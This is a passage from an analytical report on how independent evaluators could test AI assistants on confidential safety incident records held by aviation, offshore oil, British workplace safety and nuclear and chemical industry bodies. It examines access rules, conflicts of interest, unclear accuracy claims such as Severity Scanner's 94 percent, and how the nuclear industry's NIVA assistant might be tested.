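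In February the NTSB (2026) asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly tell operators when their aircraft are involved in one. It also asked the FAA to include outside parties in data sharing at every air traffic facility once the Inspector General has audited the current arrangements.

The FAA's replies became public in May. It said it had fully addressed seven of the NTSB's 33 recommendations to it and planned to do the same for more than half by the end of 2027, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. It was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions, but in many replies it said only that it was reviewing or evaluating the recommendation. The Inspector General planned to start the audit by September 2026.

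A public database would help an evaluator choose incidents by a fixed rule instead of taking whatever an airline offered. It would also make confidential records easier to recognise, because anyone could compare a test item with a published list of encounters and their locations.

### Would ASIAS admit an evaluator?

The US Aerospace Safety Team would have to approve the request. Its members include manufacturers and airlines that may build or buy the assistants under test, and those that do should stay out of decisions about which products to test and whether to publish the scores. The airlines might also have to amend their agreements with MITRE, since they own the data and agreed to particular uses of it.

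The principle most at risk of being broken is the one that limits the data to system-wide safety problems. If many airlines rely on similar assistants, an error those assistants share is a system-wide problem, so measuring it fits the principle well. There is also a precedent for studying one company's product. In 2019 ASIAS examined data on Boeing's 737 MAX for the risk that the system controlling the aircraft's pitch would run out of control. But airlines were already flying the 737 MAX, and its faults could kill passengers. Testing an assistant that an airline is only considering buying looks more like helping the airline choose a product.

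As with statistical data, a general study that names no products would be easier to justify. It could measure how often several assistants already in use misjudge whether two aircraft are converging. Airlines and unions would also see how a test works before anyone asked them to approve scores for named products.

Test items also conflict with how ASIAS normally works, because each one is an individual event and ASIAS does not evaluate individual events. Even the NTSB, investigating 67 deaths, received only high-level summaries of the confidential reports, and an AI company's contractor is unlikely to get more. An order that the FAA proposed in August 2025 may make its rules for outsiders a little clearer. It would let the FAA give protected information to third parties that show in writing a safety or security need for it, and promise to protect it and limit who sees it. But the order covers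 information the FAA receives, and MITRE holds the raw records.

The most realistic arrangement is for MITRE to run the test itself. Its staff already have access to the data, and an assistant built on a model with downloadable weights could run on MITRE's own machines. Outside experts could write the scoring rules using invented examples. Only the scores would leave MITRE, after the kind of checks that trusted research environments apply to results. Participants would be entitled to know about the test but would not need to see its items.

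MITRE would be independent only if it had not built the assistant. ASIAS already uses AI to look for patterns in its data, and the FAA used an AI model to sort reports of close calls for the NTSB's investigation. If MITRE helped develop tools like these, someone else should design the test and check the scoring.

The programme began building what it calls "enhanced, modernized" capabilities in 2025 and has described them only in general terms. An earlier upgrade, due to start operating in 2021, was meant to join records automatically. If the new system does this reliably, MITRE could assemble hundreds of joined records without merging each by hand. The system would also need a separate store for test incidents that the staff who train its AI tools cannot access. Including this store now would be easier than adding it after the tools had been trained on the whole pool.

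## Incident data held by regulators and statistical agencies

Airlines could refuse to join ASIAS, but a regulator can order every company it oversees to report, so its files also cover companies that would not volunteer. However, companies write these reports knowing that the regulator may fine or prosecute them. For offshore oil and gas, American officials had a statistical agency collect the companies' reports instead of the regulator. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, kept its own files and let some AI developers work with them.

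### How a regulator gets its records

Most of these records begin as reports that companies must file by law. In Britain, the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR) require employers to tell HSE about serious injuries, certain diseases and a list of dangerous events such as crane failures. HSE receives more than 70,000 of these reports a year, about 130 of which involve deaths, according to the British Safety Council's *Data project opens up new ways to prevent accidents*.

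Inspectors add what they find on site visits, and investigators add a much fuller file after a serious accident. Joseph Januszewski, an HSE data scientist, told the British Safety Council that investigation reports contain far more information about why an incident happened and how it could have been prevented than the employer's report does. An evaluator needs this information to score an assistant's answers.

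The main strength of compulsory reporting is coverage. American offshore operators must send yearly safety figures to their regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). The 52 companies that reported for 2024 accounted for 99.3 percent of production (BSEE, 2025).

The law requires companies to report only events above some threshold. BSEE's *SafeOCS Confidential Reporting System* (2017) acknowledges that many near misses fall below it. The 2019 overfill at Toledo, which hurt nobody and spilled nothing on the ground, is typical of the events that compulsory schemes miss. A company also has little reason to volunteer extra information to an agency that can punish it. Nobody files a report on an uneventful shift, so the evaluator has no data from normal operations with which to count an assistant's false alarms.

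### SafeOCS: one agency pays and another collects

After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, reviewers recommended that the offshore industry report near misses. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) modeled its program, SafeOCS, on aviation's reporting schemes. In August 2013 it signed an agreement with the Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), which belongs to a different government department. BSEE pays for SafeOCS, and BTS runs it. Because BTS collects the data under CIPSEA, the statistical confidentiality law, it may not show BSEE any report that identifies a company.

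If a crane on a drilling rig swings a load into a handrail and nobody is hurt, the company can report the near miss to SafeOCS, provided it has signed an agreement with BTS. The agreement sets out the kinds of event the company will share, the years covered and its rights over its own data. The company uploads a file of incidents in whatever format it already uses. According to *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data* (Collia and Moreau, 2019), BTS analysts and independent industry experts then translate each entry into standard fields, so the crane incident becomes an equipment collision during mechanical lifting. They also choose its causes from a list of 18 and, if the operator and the drilling contractor both reported it, merge the two entries.

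In the pilot, a team that included people from the participating companies then studied the pooled figures. Members were legally bound to secrecy, worked in a secure room, and could see their own company's records but not anyone else's. A disclosure board checked the draft report for anything that might identify a company, and BTS's confidentiality officer made the final decision. BSEE sees the report only when the public does, according to Collia and Pittman (2018), in *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data (ISD) Program*.

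By then the crane incident appears only as part of a total in a bar chart. An evaluator would need the entry held by BTS, and even that may lack detail. After the pilot, BTS encouraged companies to send investigation reports, photographs and fuller descriptions, and to stop redacting details that would help the analysts.

Reporting failures of safety equipment, by contrast, is compulsory. If a crew tests a blowout preventer, the stack of valves that can seal a well in an emergency, and finds a leak, the operator must notify BTS within 30 days. The report identifies the rig, the well and the failed part, and describes what the crew observed and what caused the failure. BTS publishes totals on a public dashboard every month, but BSEE cannot see the identifiable reports, even though its own rule requires operators to file them.

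This arrangement gives companies less reason to fear reporting honestly, but it also makes it harder for BSEE to catch those that file nothing. In 2017, the first full year of compulsory reporting, 18 of 25 operators reported 1,129 failures, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. BSEE could tell that seven operators had reported nothing, but not which seven. Four operators accounted for 81.8 percent of the failures, though they drilled only 32.7 percent of the new wells. Those four may have used more complicated equipment, or the others may have reported less diligently. The rate of reported failures also fell by about half from 2016, from 122.3 to 59.8 per 1,000 days of blowout-preventer use, but BSEE cannot tell from the totals alone how much of that drop came from better equipment.

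### Would the failure reports make good test items?

The 1,129 failures from 2017 are enough to score an assistant fairly precisely. But about 920 of them came from four operators, so the score would mostly measure how well the assistant understands those companies' equipment.

The recorded causes are a weaker basis for reference answers. The form allows only one root cause per failure, and in both 2016 and 2017 the most common was "wear and tear". An assistant that always gave that answer would score fairly well without diagnosing anything. When crews had to pull up the whole stack unexpectedly in 2017, BTS expected a full analysis of each failed component, but companies sent only 12 of the 18 components ashore for one.

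In *SafeOCS, False Root Causes, and Blowout Repeats*, a blog post for a company that sells root-cause analysis, Clark (2026) calculates that scheduled checks caught 81.9 percent of the failures reported between August 2024 and July 2025. These cases could test an assistant that helps plan maintenance, but they are less useful for testing one that advises a driller during an emergency because they contain few decisions made under pressure.

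BTS has also been replacing free text on the form with drop-down menus, because standard answers are easier to count. This suits a statistical agency, but an evaluator would rather have the crew's own description of the leak. BTS could add one optional text box for that description and ask what the crew first thought was wrong.

### What 3 percent and 59 percent measured

The voluntary part of SafeOCS opened in May 2015 and attracted almost no participants. Eighteen months later, BSEE's Doug Morris told Gentile (2016), an energy reporter, that there had been a "lukewarm response". A couple of large companies had promised to join, but only verbally. Morris attributed the low participation partly to companies' doubts that the government would protect their reports.

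The original design probably made things worse. BSEE had wanted individual workers to report events as they happened, much as pilots do, but at public meetings in 2014 companies said they would rather check the details and submit them themselves. The scheme also offered companies only confidentiality for their reports, whereas a pilot who reports to NASA can avoid a penalty for the violation.

BSEE responded by routing the compulsory failure reports through the same system, hoping that companies would come to trust it. BTS then recruited nine companies for a pilot and let them help decide which data to collect. In July 2018 BSEE's director, Scott Angelle, announced that participation had risen to 59 percent, from 3 percent when he became director. BSEE (2018) published his remark in a press release about the compulsory failure reports and did not explain what the percentages measured.

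The 59 percent is almost certainly a share of oil and gas production. Offshore Engineer (2019) reports that operators in the voluntary scheme accounted for 3 percent of American offshore production in 2016 and 85 percent in 2018, so the 59 percent presumably falls between those dates. Because it measures production, it doesn't show how many companies had joined or how many of their near misses they reported.

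The increase could have come from very few companies. Only six of the nine companies in the pilot were operators, and they were due to sign agreements and send their data between April and June 2018, just before Angelle's announcement. BSEE received compulsory safety returns from 58 operating companies for that year. If the six were the only operators taking part in July, about a tenth of operating companies accounted for the whole 59 percent.

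Recruiting the largest producers was still an achievement, but the pilot collected fewer near misses than its purpose suggests. The nine companies supplied 8,631 events from 2014 to 2017. About 80 percent had consequences such as an injury, a spill or damage, leaving roughly 1,700 without any. More than half of all the events involved personal safety, which includes many ordinary slips and trips. One useful lesson was that defective platform grating had caused many falls.

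The pilot also suggests that regulatory thresholds influence what companies record internally. Collia and Moreau found that some companies' records of property damage followed the dollar threshold in the regulations, so information on smaller losses was patchy. A voluntary scheme cannot fill these gaps if companies never recorded the losses.

The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS) still runs SafeOCS. In a notice dated 27 April 2026, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Renewal of a Previously Approved Information Collection*, it sought permission to continue the voluntary collection, and it took comments until 26 June. The latest public participation figure seems to be the 85 percent for 2018. According to Safety+Health, a 2023 National Academies review found that some operators and contractors still did not take part. The absence of contractors is a serious gap because they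 do at least 80 percent of the work offshore.

### Discovering Safety

In September 2018 HSE used £10 million from Lloyd's Register Foundation, a safety charity, to start Discovering Safety, a programme to find out what AI could do with HSE's records. The programme drew on 50 years of reports and investigations, according to the foundation's *Discovering Safety*, and the archive was growing by more than 182,000 reports a year. That is far more than the number of RIDDOR reports, presumably because it includes complaints and other concerns that people raise with HSE.

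Much of the work went into tools for preventing accidents. One project searched past reports for the causes of chemical leaks, and another added construction risks to architects' 3D models so that designers could remove hazards before construction.

In 2019 the Safetytech Accelerator, which Lloyd's Register had set up the year before, ran a competition that gave AI companies a way to work with HSE. Start-ups pitched ideas to win a three-month pilot with HSE's data scientists, worth £25,000 in research time. The first winner, Ohalo, proposed to remove personal details from RIDDOR reports automatically. HSE had found that removing these details by hand was one of the main obstacles to sharing the reports.

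HSE's *Discovering Safety is a Springboard to Success for Start-ups* reports that Ohalo's software processed 600,000 records in 1.4 days with 99 percent accuracy, and estimates that the job would normally take 12.5 years. The page does not explain how accuracy was measured. If the software completely cleaned 99 percent of the records, 6,000 still contained something identifying. If it caught 99 percent of the identifying details, and each record had five, only 0.99⁵, or 95 percent, of the records would be fully clean, leaving about 29,000 with identifying details. Either result is good enough for a first pass, but people would need to check the records before the whole set could be published.

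The published accounts may also be biased. HSE wrote its account to attract more start-ups. *Learning from innovation* (2025), Lloyd's Register Foundation's review of 26 of the accelerator's published case studies, notes that the accelerator regards them primarily as marketing material and keeps further technical reports in-house.

### Severity Scanner and its 94 percent

Severity Scanner was the closest the programme came to testing AI on incident records. A company gives the software accounts of its own incidents, and the software flags those it must report under RIDDOR. The tool uses data from HSE and technology from an earlier Lloyd's Register product, and its developers piloted it with Mitchells & Butlers, which runs pubs and restaurants. SHP's *Lloyd's Register partners with regulator to apply machine learning* says the tool would help businesses protect themselves from investigation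 and fines.

HSE's *Introducing a machine-learning solution to RIDDOR incident reporting*, a bulletin for subscribers, says the tool can assess thousands of reports in minutes "with a 94% accuracy". The bulletin introduces a video by Ran Merkazy, a Lloyd's Register vice-president, and the same figure appears in an advertisement for a webinar where he was due to speak. Neither the bulletin nor the advertisement explains who measured the accuracy, how many incidents were used, or who decided the right answers. Lloyd's Register may have calculated the figure during the pilot, but that is a guess.

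These gaps make the figure hard to interpret. Suppose a company logs 10,000 incidents and is legally required to report 300 of them. Software that flagged nothing would be 97 percent accurate. A tool with 94 percent accuracy makes 600 mistakes. Those could be 600 needless reports, which would waste some time, or 300 needless reports and 300 missed ones, in which case the tool would miss every incident the company had to report.

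It is also uncertain which incidents were reportable. HSE's archive consists largely of incidents that somebody chose to report, so the developers presumably needed a company's full log to find examples that were not reportable. Employers also report events that they don't have to, and HSE's *Cost-benefits detailed analysis* of possible changes to the rules describes this as a problem worth tackling. Software trained on employers' past decisions would copy their over-reporting, and a test scored against those decisions would mark it as correct.

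None of the organisations behind the 94 percent figure was well placed to judge the tool impartially. Lloyd's Register built it, and the foundation that paid for the programme owns Lloyd's Register. HSE supplied the data and publicised the result. A more convincing test would have had inspectors judge a few hundred new incidents without seeing the tool's answers, then published separate figures for missed and needless reports. HSE had the inspectors and incidents to do this cheaply.

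### What outsiders can get now

The foundation's funding ended in 2025. In 2023, HSE told the British Safety Council that it would share a first set of data from its new data warehouse with a few selected users, who could build their own products with it. HSE does not mention such a release in *Data and analytics*, its description of its services, updated in January 2026. The services HSE describes there are published statistics, paid research and consultancy, and "regulatory sandboxes", where it works with companies to try out new technology. The best known sandbox is for construction. In *Data Sets*, HSE asks people to email for access to some of the other tools and projects.

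An independent evaluator could therefore propose a joint project, but has no standing right to use the reports and no published procedure for applying. The programme left HSE with better analysis for its own work. A dataset for outsiders would have needed someone to keep cleaning, checking and releasing it after the grant ran out.

Two other public bodies publish their incident reports. Under the European Union's Seveso Directive, national authorities must report major chemical accidents to eMARS, a database that the European Commission runs, and can add near misses of particular technical interest. Anyone can read the reports, which do not name the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes event reports that name the plant. A plant must file one within 60 days of discovering a reportable event, with a narrative of what happened, the causes and the corrective actions.

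| Source | Must companies report? | Can the regulator see who reported? | What can outsiders get? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOCS near misses | No | No | Totals and analysis |
| SafeOCS equipment failures | Yes | No | Totals and analysis |
| HSE's archive | Yes, above a threshold | Yes | Statistics, and joint projects by arrangement |
| eMARS | Yes, for major accidents | Yes | Reports without company names |
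| US nuclear event reports | Yes | Yes | Full reports with the plant's name |

The nuclear reports are the most detailed of the public ones and would make excellent test items if they were not already on the web, where AI developers can train on them. The commission could still get some use out of new reports by testing AI assistants on each one before publishing it. Plants already have 60 days to file, and even a short further delay might annoy the public, so an evaluator would have to finish within days.

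### Would companies report less?

A test could turn into an inspection. Suppose HSE asked a company for its full incident log to test a tool like Severity Scanner. If HSE's experts classed an unreported incident as reportable, they would have evidence of an offence. A sensible lawyer would tell the company to refuse, or to demand a written promise that inspectors would never see the log.

Testing AI on reports that the regulator already has is much less threatening to companies, because it reveals little about them that the regulator could not already read. Compulsory reports are therefore the easiest place for a regulator to start. However, companies might later begin to write shorter reports if they noticed that experts were rereading them closely.

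The experience of American nuclear plants suggests that companies can keep reporting to an agency that punishes them. But failing to report is a violation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating plant, so a plant that hid an event would run a real risk of getting caught. Few other regulators can watch companies so closely. Reports to the FAA's near-collision scheme fell sharply after the agency withdrew its promise of immunity, and that is probably a better guide to what would happen with voluntary reports.

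Keeping voluntary reports secret from the regulator helps but clearly isn't enough, since SafeOCS was stuck at 3 percent even with the full protection of CIPSEA. Companies joined after they gained a say in the program's design and could send data without reformatting it. An agency that wants to test AI on near misses should expect to offer the same terms, and to show companies the rules of the test before they send any data.

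### Is a regulator an independent evaluator?

A regulator usually neither builds nor buys the assistant, so it is independent in the ordinary sense and has no sales to protect. But it can have other stakes in the result.

Some regulators have their own products. HSE now offers an online Accident and Near-miss Tool that flags incidents that may be reportable under RIDDOR, as Severity Scanner was meant to do. If HSE tested Severity Scanner today, it would be evaluating a competitor to its own tool. HSE also sells advice to companies that might use such tools.

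Taking reference answers from a regulator's own investigations creates a subtler problem, because the regulator's decisions sometimes contributed to the incident. For example, the FAA refused to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart near Reagan National. An assistant that pointed to that refusal would be giving a good answer, but the FAA might be reluctant to score it as one.

A good score can also constrain the regulator. If a refinery followed bad advice from an assistant that its regulator had rated highly, the refinery would surely cite the rating in its defence. The regulator might then be slow to blame the assistant. To avoid this situation, it might decide not to publish any clear score.

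Separating the jobs would deal with most of this. The agency that holds the records could run the assistant on them, while experts from outside the regulator wrote the reference answers and decided how to score the assistant. The regulator would pay, and would learn the scores when everyone else did. SafeOCS already works this way for statistics, and BTS trains industry experts and requires them to keep the data confidential. BTS's lawyers would first have to decide whether testing a commercial product counts as a statistical purpose. If they decided it did, the equipment-failure reports would be the natural first test, because operators are required to keep submitting them.

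## Closed databases run by industries themselves

An industry can also run its own closed incident database, where companies submit their incidents and can read everyone else's, but regulators and other outsiders have no access. The American nuclear and chemical industries each have one. Nuclear plants press each other hard to report, and in 2026 they began searching their shared records with an AI assistant. Chemical companies face much less pressure to report, and their database has stayed small.

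### Why nuclear plants report to each other

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO inspects their plants and runs their shared event database, the Industry Reporting and Information System (IRIS). Plants also report equipment failures to INPO, along with how long the equipment ran and how often it had to start. Engineers can use this data to calculate failure rates, which they can't do with the reports that pilots send to NASA.

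INPO got this job partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), in its action plan after Three Mile Island, left the industry's reviews of operating experience to INPO. The NRC then postponed a rule to create its own reporting system, and endorsed INPO's plan to take over the database of equipment failures. By about 1982, American plants alone were producing several thousand event reports a year, according to a document in the NRC's files. Reading them all was expensive for any one utility, so INPO set up a central service to screen them.

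The plants have strong reasons to report. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers, the owners of all other reactors have to help pay. Devanney, a blogger who thinks far more highly of INPO than of the NRC, argues that this means the plants insure each other. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to buy insurance.

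INPO also sends teams of experienced operators to inspect every plant. An inspector who reads a plant's maintenance files can presumably notice an event missing from the database, and the managers would have to explain the omission to people who know the job.

An accident at one plant also hurts the others. Trey Lauderdale, who founded the start-up that built the industry's AI assistant, told Power Magazine that he kept hearing the saying "An accident at any plant is an accident at every plant." Lauderdale stands to gain from plants sharing their data, but Three Mile Island supports the saying, since the accident led to new rules for plants that were not at fault.

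The NRC also gives plants a reason to read the reports. In 1988 it agreed to check what INPO had already sent out before issuing its own notice. According to the NRC (1999), its enforcement policy listed industry notices among the warnings that a plant could be faulted for missing.

The public cannot read INPO's records, and a federal appeals court upheld that secrecy in 1992. But under a contract between INPO and the NRC, Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, has received the equipment-failure data every quarter. It may publish industry averages but not reports that identify a plant. The raw records can be inconsistent, so the laboratory's engineers first sort the failures into standard categories. In an NRC-sponsored study, Liu, Ma and Lane reviewed IRIS records of digital control system problems alongside the NRC's public event reports. An evaluator would need people with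 these skills to write reference answers.

### The chemical industry's pool

In 1995 a group of companies asked the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), for a shared database of accidents. The Process Safety Incident Database (PSID) began in 1997 with software that Exxon had developed for its own incidents and licensed without charge. In *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)*, Vaughan and Kelly list 24 members, including Dow, DuPont and Shell.

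To report a heater fire at a member's plant, an employee fills in a form with 13 required fields and four optional ones, including the type of equipment, what happened and what the company learned. The form does not require the city or the day, and the year and state are optional. The company's PSID administrator must approve the report before it enters the database, according to AIChE's *Participation in PSID*. In the original design, an administrator at CCPS then checked that the account made sense, sent any questions back to the company, and destroyed every record of who had submitted it.

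The CCPS contract lets members use the data inside their own companies but not share it with third parties. Someone at every members' meeting must act as an antitrust monitor and keep the discussion to technical topics. Regulators and other government bodies cannot join. Companies may also leave out any incident that could end up in court, so the worst accidents are probably the most likely to be missing.

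Members have learned from the pooled data. About a third of the incidents in the early data were fires, and fired heaters started more of them than any other equipment did. At least one company then began a special audit of its heaters and planned to rewrite its operating procedures.

CCPS puts the pool's total at over 710 incidents. Exxon alone had nearly 10,000 in its own database when the pool was starting, though those records went back to 1975 and included injuries unrelated to chemical processes. The total is also low by the pool's own rules. Members originally had to send one to ten incidents a year, depending on their sales, and the current guidance asks for at least one. If the 24 companies had each sent one a year, they would have reached 720 in 30 years.

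The likely reason is that a company gains little from sending more. Submitting one incident gives it access to all the others. Submitting a second takes more of its engineers' time and adds some legal risk, but brings no further benefit. Nobody checks whether a chemical company has left incidents out, and a fire at one plant rarely causes trouble for its competitors. CCPS seems aware of the problem. Its steering committee's duties include creating incentives to submit incidents, and in 2024 AIChE planned a team of volunteers to help companies write them up. Mergers have probably reduced submissions too, since Exxon has merged with Mobil, and Dow has bought both Union Carbide and Rohm and Haas.

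### An open database that is even smaller

DECHEMA, a German chemical engineering society, has run a database since 1996 that anyone can read online for free. By 2016 it held only a little more than 140 incidents, so secrecy alone does not explain the size of the American pool. *History Does Not Have to Repeat Itself* (Mitropetros and Gasche, 2016) describes how the German database works.

A company anywhere in the world emails its internal report in any format. A technical officer removes the sender's name, the year, the company and the location, then passes the text to a working party of experts. The experts reject the report if it repeats a lesson already in the database. Otherwise they reconstruct the incident, ask the company for missing facts, and cut every detail readers do not need. They often replace the names of substances with a hazard such as "flammable", and leave out photographs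 if the text is clear without them. The work can take several years. Once the group has accepted or rejected the report, the officer permanently erases the record of who sent it.

DECHEMA's database is therefore small mostly by design. It adds about seven incidents a year because each one takes so much expert time. Its working party includes people from public authorities, yet German companies have kept sending reports, so the American pool may not need to exclude governments completely. However, nobody knows how many reports German companies withheld.

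The published DECHEMA reports are poor material for an evaluator because they are short, state the cause, and are on the web in two languages. The working party's discussions would be much more useful. Mitropetros and Gasche note that the final version of a report can contain more causes and different lessons than the company's own report, so the experts already check reference answers. The group could write a test item while the officer still knows whom to ask for the alarm log. It would have to set some incidents aside for testing before it published them.

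The incidents in the American pool are not public, and 710 are enough for a fairly precise score. But the entries are summaries, and CCPS cannot ask for the raw data behind an entry if it no longer knows which company sent it. Members' staff can also read the entries, so an AI assistant built by a member might have been trained on them.

Under the contract, CCPS owns the pooled data, and members may not release it or discuss it with outsiders without CCPS's written approval. An evaluator would therefore need permission from one organisation instead of from every company. The ban on government bodies would apply to a government laboratory. A member could probably test an assistant for its own use with a model running on its own computers, but using a hosted model would send entries to a third party. The member might also need approval to publish the score, since the rules cover all output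 from the system.

### How NIVA searches the nuclear records

INPO's records now feed the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), the most direct use so far of AI on a closed pool of incident records. INPO sponsored the project, and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, managed it. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the nuclear industry's trade association, provided technical help. According to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), the three bodies chose Atomic Canyon, a California start-up, to build NIVA after a competition. On 18 August 2026, after a six-month pilot, they announced that all member plants could use it.

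NIVA's search models, called FERMI, convert text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then look for records whose numbers are close to those of the question. An engineer who asks whether other plants have had a pump bearing overheat soon after maintenance could therefore find a report that called the problem "high bearing temperature", which a keyword search would miss. A language model then writes an answer based on the records found and cites them. This general method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

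The FERMI model was trained on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in Tennessee. According to ORNL, FERMI learned the industry's vocabulary from more than 53 million public pages in the NRC's document system. NIVA adds confidential material, such as INPO's event records, by looking it up when somebody asks a question. This is safer than training on the material, because INPO can delete a record from the search index or block a user, while removing a record from a trained model is very hard.

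NIVA has two main parts. One answers questions from regulations, standards and technical reports. The other, which INPO leads, searches operating experience in IRIS and in documents from INPO, EPRI and NEI. A separate Atomic Canyon product, Neutron, connects to a single plant's own procedures and maintenance history, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

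*Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), an EPRI presentation to an NRC symposium, gives the most detail on who controls the data. Each partner organisation keeps control of its own data and infrastructure, which seems to be what Austin means by calling the platform "federated". Pilot users needed an INPO login and special permission. The oversight committee consists of INPO, EPRI, NEI and five operators: Constellation, PG&E, Southern, Ontario Power Generation and NextEra.

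World Nuclear News names FERMI as the search engine but does not name the model that writes the answers, so it is unclear whether passages from INPO's records are sent to an outside developer each time someone asks a question.

The closed pool allowed the industry to move quickly. The partners were still gathering requirements in the third quarter of 2025, and the whole fleet had access about a year later. By comparison, airlines took eight years just to let ASIAS join their flight data to radar tracks. INPO already had the records and the plants' trust, and the people asking the questions belonged to the organisations that had supplied them.

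### What the pilot measured

Neither the industry bodies nor Atomic Canyon seems to have published a measure of how accurate NIVA was in the pilot. Austin expected the pilot to show how much a full version would cost. Austin also labelled every screenshot in the presentation "unverified output", which is a sensible warning on a demonstration rather than evidence of mistakes.

Axios reports that INPO, EPRI and NEI worked with Atomic Canyon "to develop and validate the tool". If so, the sponsor, the project manager, the trade association and the supplier validated it. Constellation, which runs 21 reactors, was a technical contributor, a member of the oversight committee and an early user. None of these organizations is independent of both the developer and the customers.

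The published accuracy figures are for other systems. In 2024 Atomic Canyon announced that its search model put the correct result in the top ten about 98 percent of the time and in the top five about 93 percent. The company and Oak Ridge had built both the model and the benchmark. The figures cover only document search, not mistakes the language model makes when it writes an answer.

EPRI's figure is for a different assistant, which answers questions about dismantling old plants. Czeszumska (2026), in *AI in Action*, reports that 80 percent of its answers to questions selected by experts were correct or partially correct. Without separate figures for the two, it is unclear how often an engineer would get a fully correct answer. This was an early test of a proof of concept, and the finished tool may do better.

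In its account of the launch, Nuclear Engineering International reports that field-testing at PG&E's Diablo Canyon plant, where Atomic Canyon installed an earlier product, "proved" that the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors. The magazine doesn't say how many questions were asked, what counted as a dangerous error or who checked the answers. Until those details are available, the statement is best treated as a supplier's claim.

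Atomic Canyon can partly answer these doubts because NIVA cites its sources, so engineers can check whether an answer misstates a record. But checking citations does not reveal a relevant record that the search missed. If NIVA finds three reports of overheated bearings and misses a fourth that describes the actual fault, all of its citations will be accurate and the engineer will have no reason to keep looking.

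Even a very good search will miss some records. If an event had five relevant records and NIVA had an independent 98 percent chance of finding each one, it would find all five only about 90 percent of the time (0.98⁵). Six months of ordinary use would reveal few of these omissions, because users rarely learn what a search missed.

The risk is limited for now. NIVA and a rival product from the company Nuclearn work under human oversight and are kept away from plant operations, according to an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). But the next part of NIVA will suggest which equipment may have failed and take engineers through the diagnosis step by step. Austin's schedule called for this troubleshooting module in the second quarter of 2026, but at the August launch it was still in development, with a restricted pilot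 due later in the year.

### Tests on public nuclear documents

Atomic Canyon has a separate plan to test AI for nuclear plants using public material. In September 2025 it announced a partnership with Idaho National Laboratory to build a benchmark, according to Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (2025). The tasks would include finding documents, checking compliance with regulations and answering technical questions. The partners promised to release the data, scoring criteria and software under open licences, and gave themselves six months. That period ended in March 2026, and they do not seem to have released the benchmark yet.

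Lauderdale told Latitude Media that he wanted "a neutral third party" for the project. Idaho, which is contributing nuclear expertise and curated public datasets, is more neutral than a vendor. But Atomic Canyon is writing the evaluation software and will presumably enter its own products. It also trained FERMI on the NRC's public documents, an obvious source for the benchmark, so FERMI could do well partly because its training included the same material. A competitor could at least inspect an open benchmark and complain, which it cannot do with NIVA's pilot.

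University researchers rely on public documents too. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) tested models on the exam that people must pass to operate a reactor, using only NRC and Department of Energy publications. The NRC partly funded the work. *NuclearQAv2* (2026) contains about 1,240 questions on nuclear engineering, which experts and language models wrote from technical documents. Both benchmarks can show whether a model knows how a reactor works, but not whether an assistant would find the right precedent in IRIS or recognise that a new event has none.

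A research facility has come closer to testing an assistant on real operating records. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) describes an assistant for staff at the APS, an X-ray source at Argonne National Laboratory. The team built a 50-question benchmark by sampling documents from the facility's own collection, including logbook entries about equipment trips, and having a language model write a question and answer from each one. They then checked whether performance on the benchmark carried over to verbatim questions from staff.

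INPO could copy that comparison. Questions written from a record tend to repeat its wording, which makes the record easier to find, while a tired engineer describes the problem differently. The APS method still has limits as a safety test because the facility was judging its own assistant. Each answer was also already in the collection the assistant searched, so the benchmark mainly measures whether the assistant can find and explain what someone has written down.

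### How an outsider could test NIVA

No outsider appears to have tested NIVA on real events. If a test item came from an event in IRIS, NIVA could find the report on that event and repeat the investigators' conclusion. An outside evaluator would first have to remove that report from the search index, along with any INPO summary or EPRI study that discussed the event.

A simpler method is to freeze a copy of NIVA on a set date and test it on events that plants report afterwards. Engineers would keep using the live version, so no plant would have to wait for a new warning. The evaluator could ask the frozen copy for precedents and compare its list with one that experienced engineers compiled by hand. For the troubleshooting module, the evaluator could cut each record off at the point where the plant began its diagnosis.

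Idaho National Laboratory would be a natural choice to run the test. It has worked with INPO's data for years, and its engineers already judge how equipment failed. A score averaged over hundreds of events would reveal less about any plant than the industry averages the laboratory may already publish. INPO would still have to agree to the new use, and the laboratory's partnership with Atomic Canyon is a conflict of interest. The laboratory could assign staff with no role in the benchmark, or INPO could hire a different laboratory on similar terms.

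EPRI also knows how to run such a test, since it built a power-sector benchmark. But it leads the work on NIVA's troubleshooting module and has its own troubleshooting chatbot, TroubleBot, so it should not have the final say on the score.

The plants might reasonably reply that they do not need an outsider, because they would suffer the consequences of bad advice, they share liability for one another's accidents, and INPO is used to criticising its members in private. These are good reasons to think INPO would act on a fault it knew about, but weaker reasons to think it would find one, because users do not see the records that NIVA misses. INPO also has a stake in the project's success. Lauderdale described the launch to Axios as "validation of us as a company and a platform", and Atomic Canyon hopes it will lead to more contracts with individual plants, which would have no independent score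 to consult before signing.

Secrecy also keeps the results from others with a legitimate interest in them, including the NRC and plants in other countries that are considering similar tools. INPO could publish the number of events, the share of precedents that NIVA found and the number of dangerous answers without releasing any records. The best time to start publishing is during the troubleshooting pilot, while a poor score could still delay the rollout.

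## Bringing the AI to the data: trusted research environments

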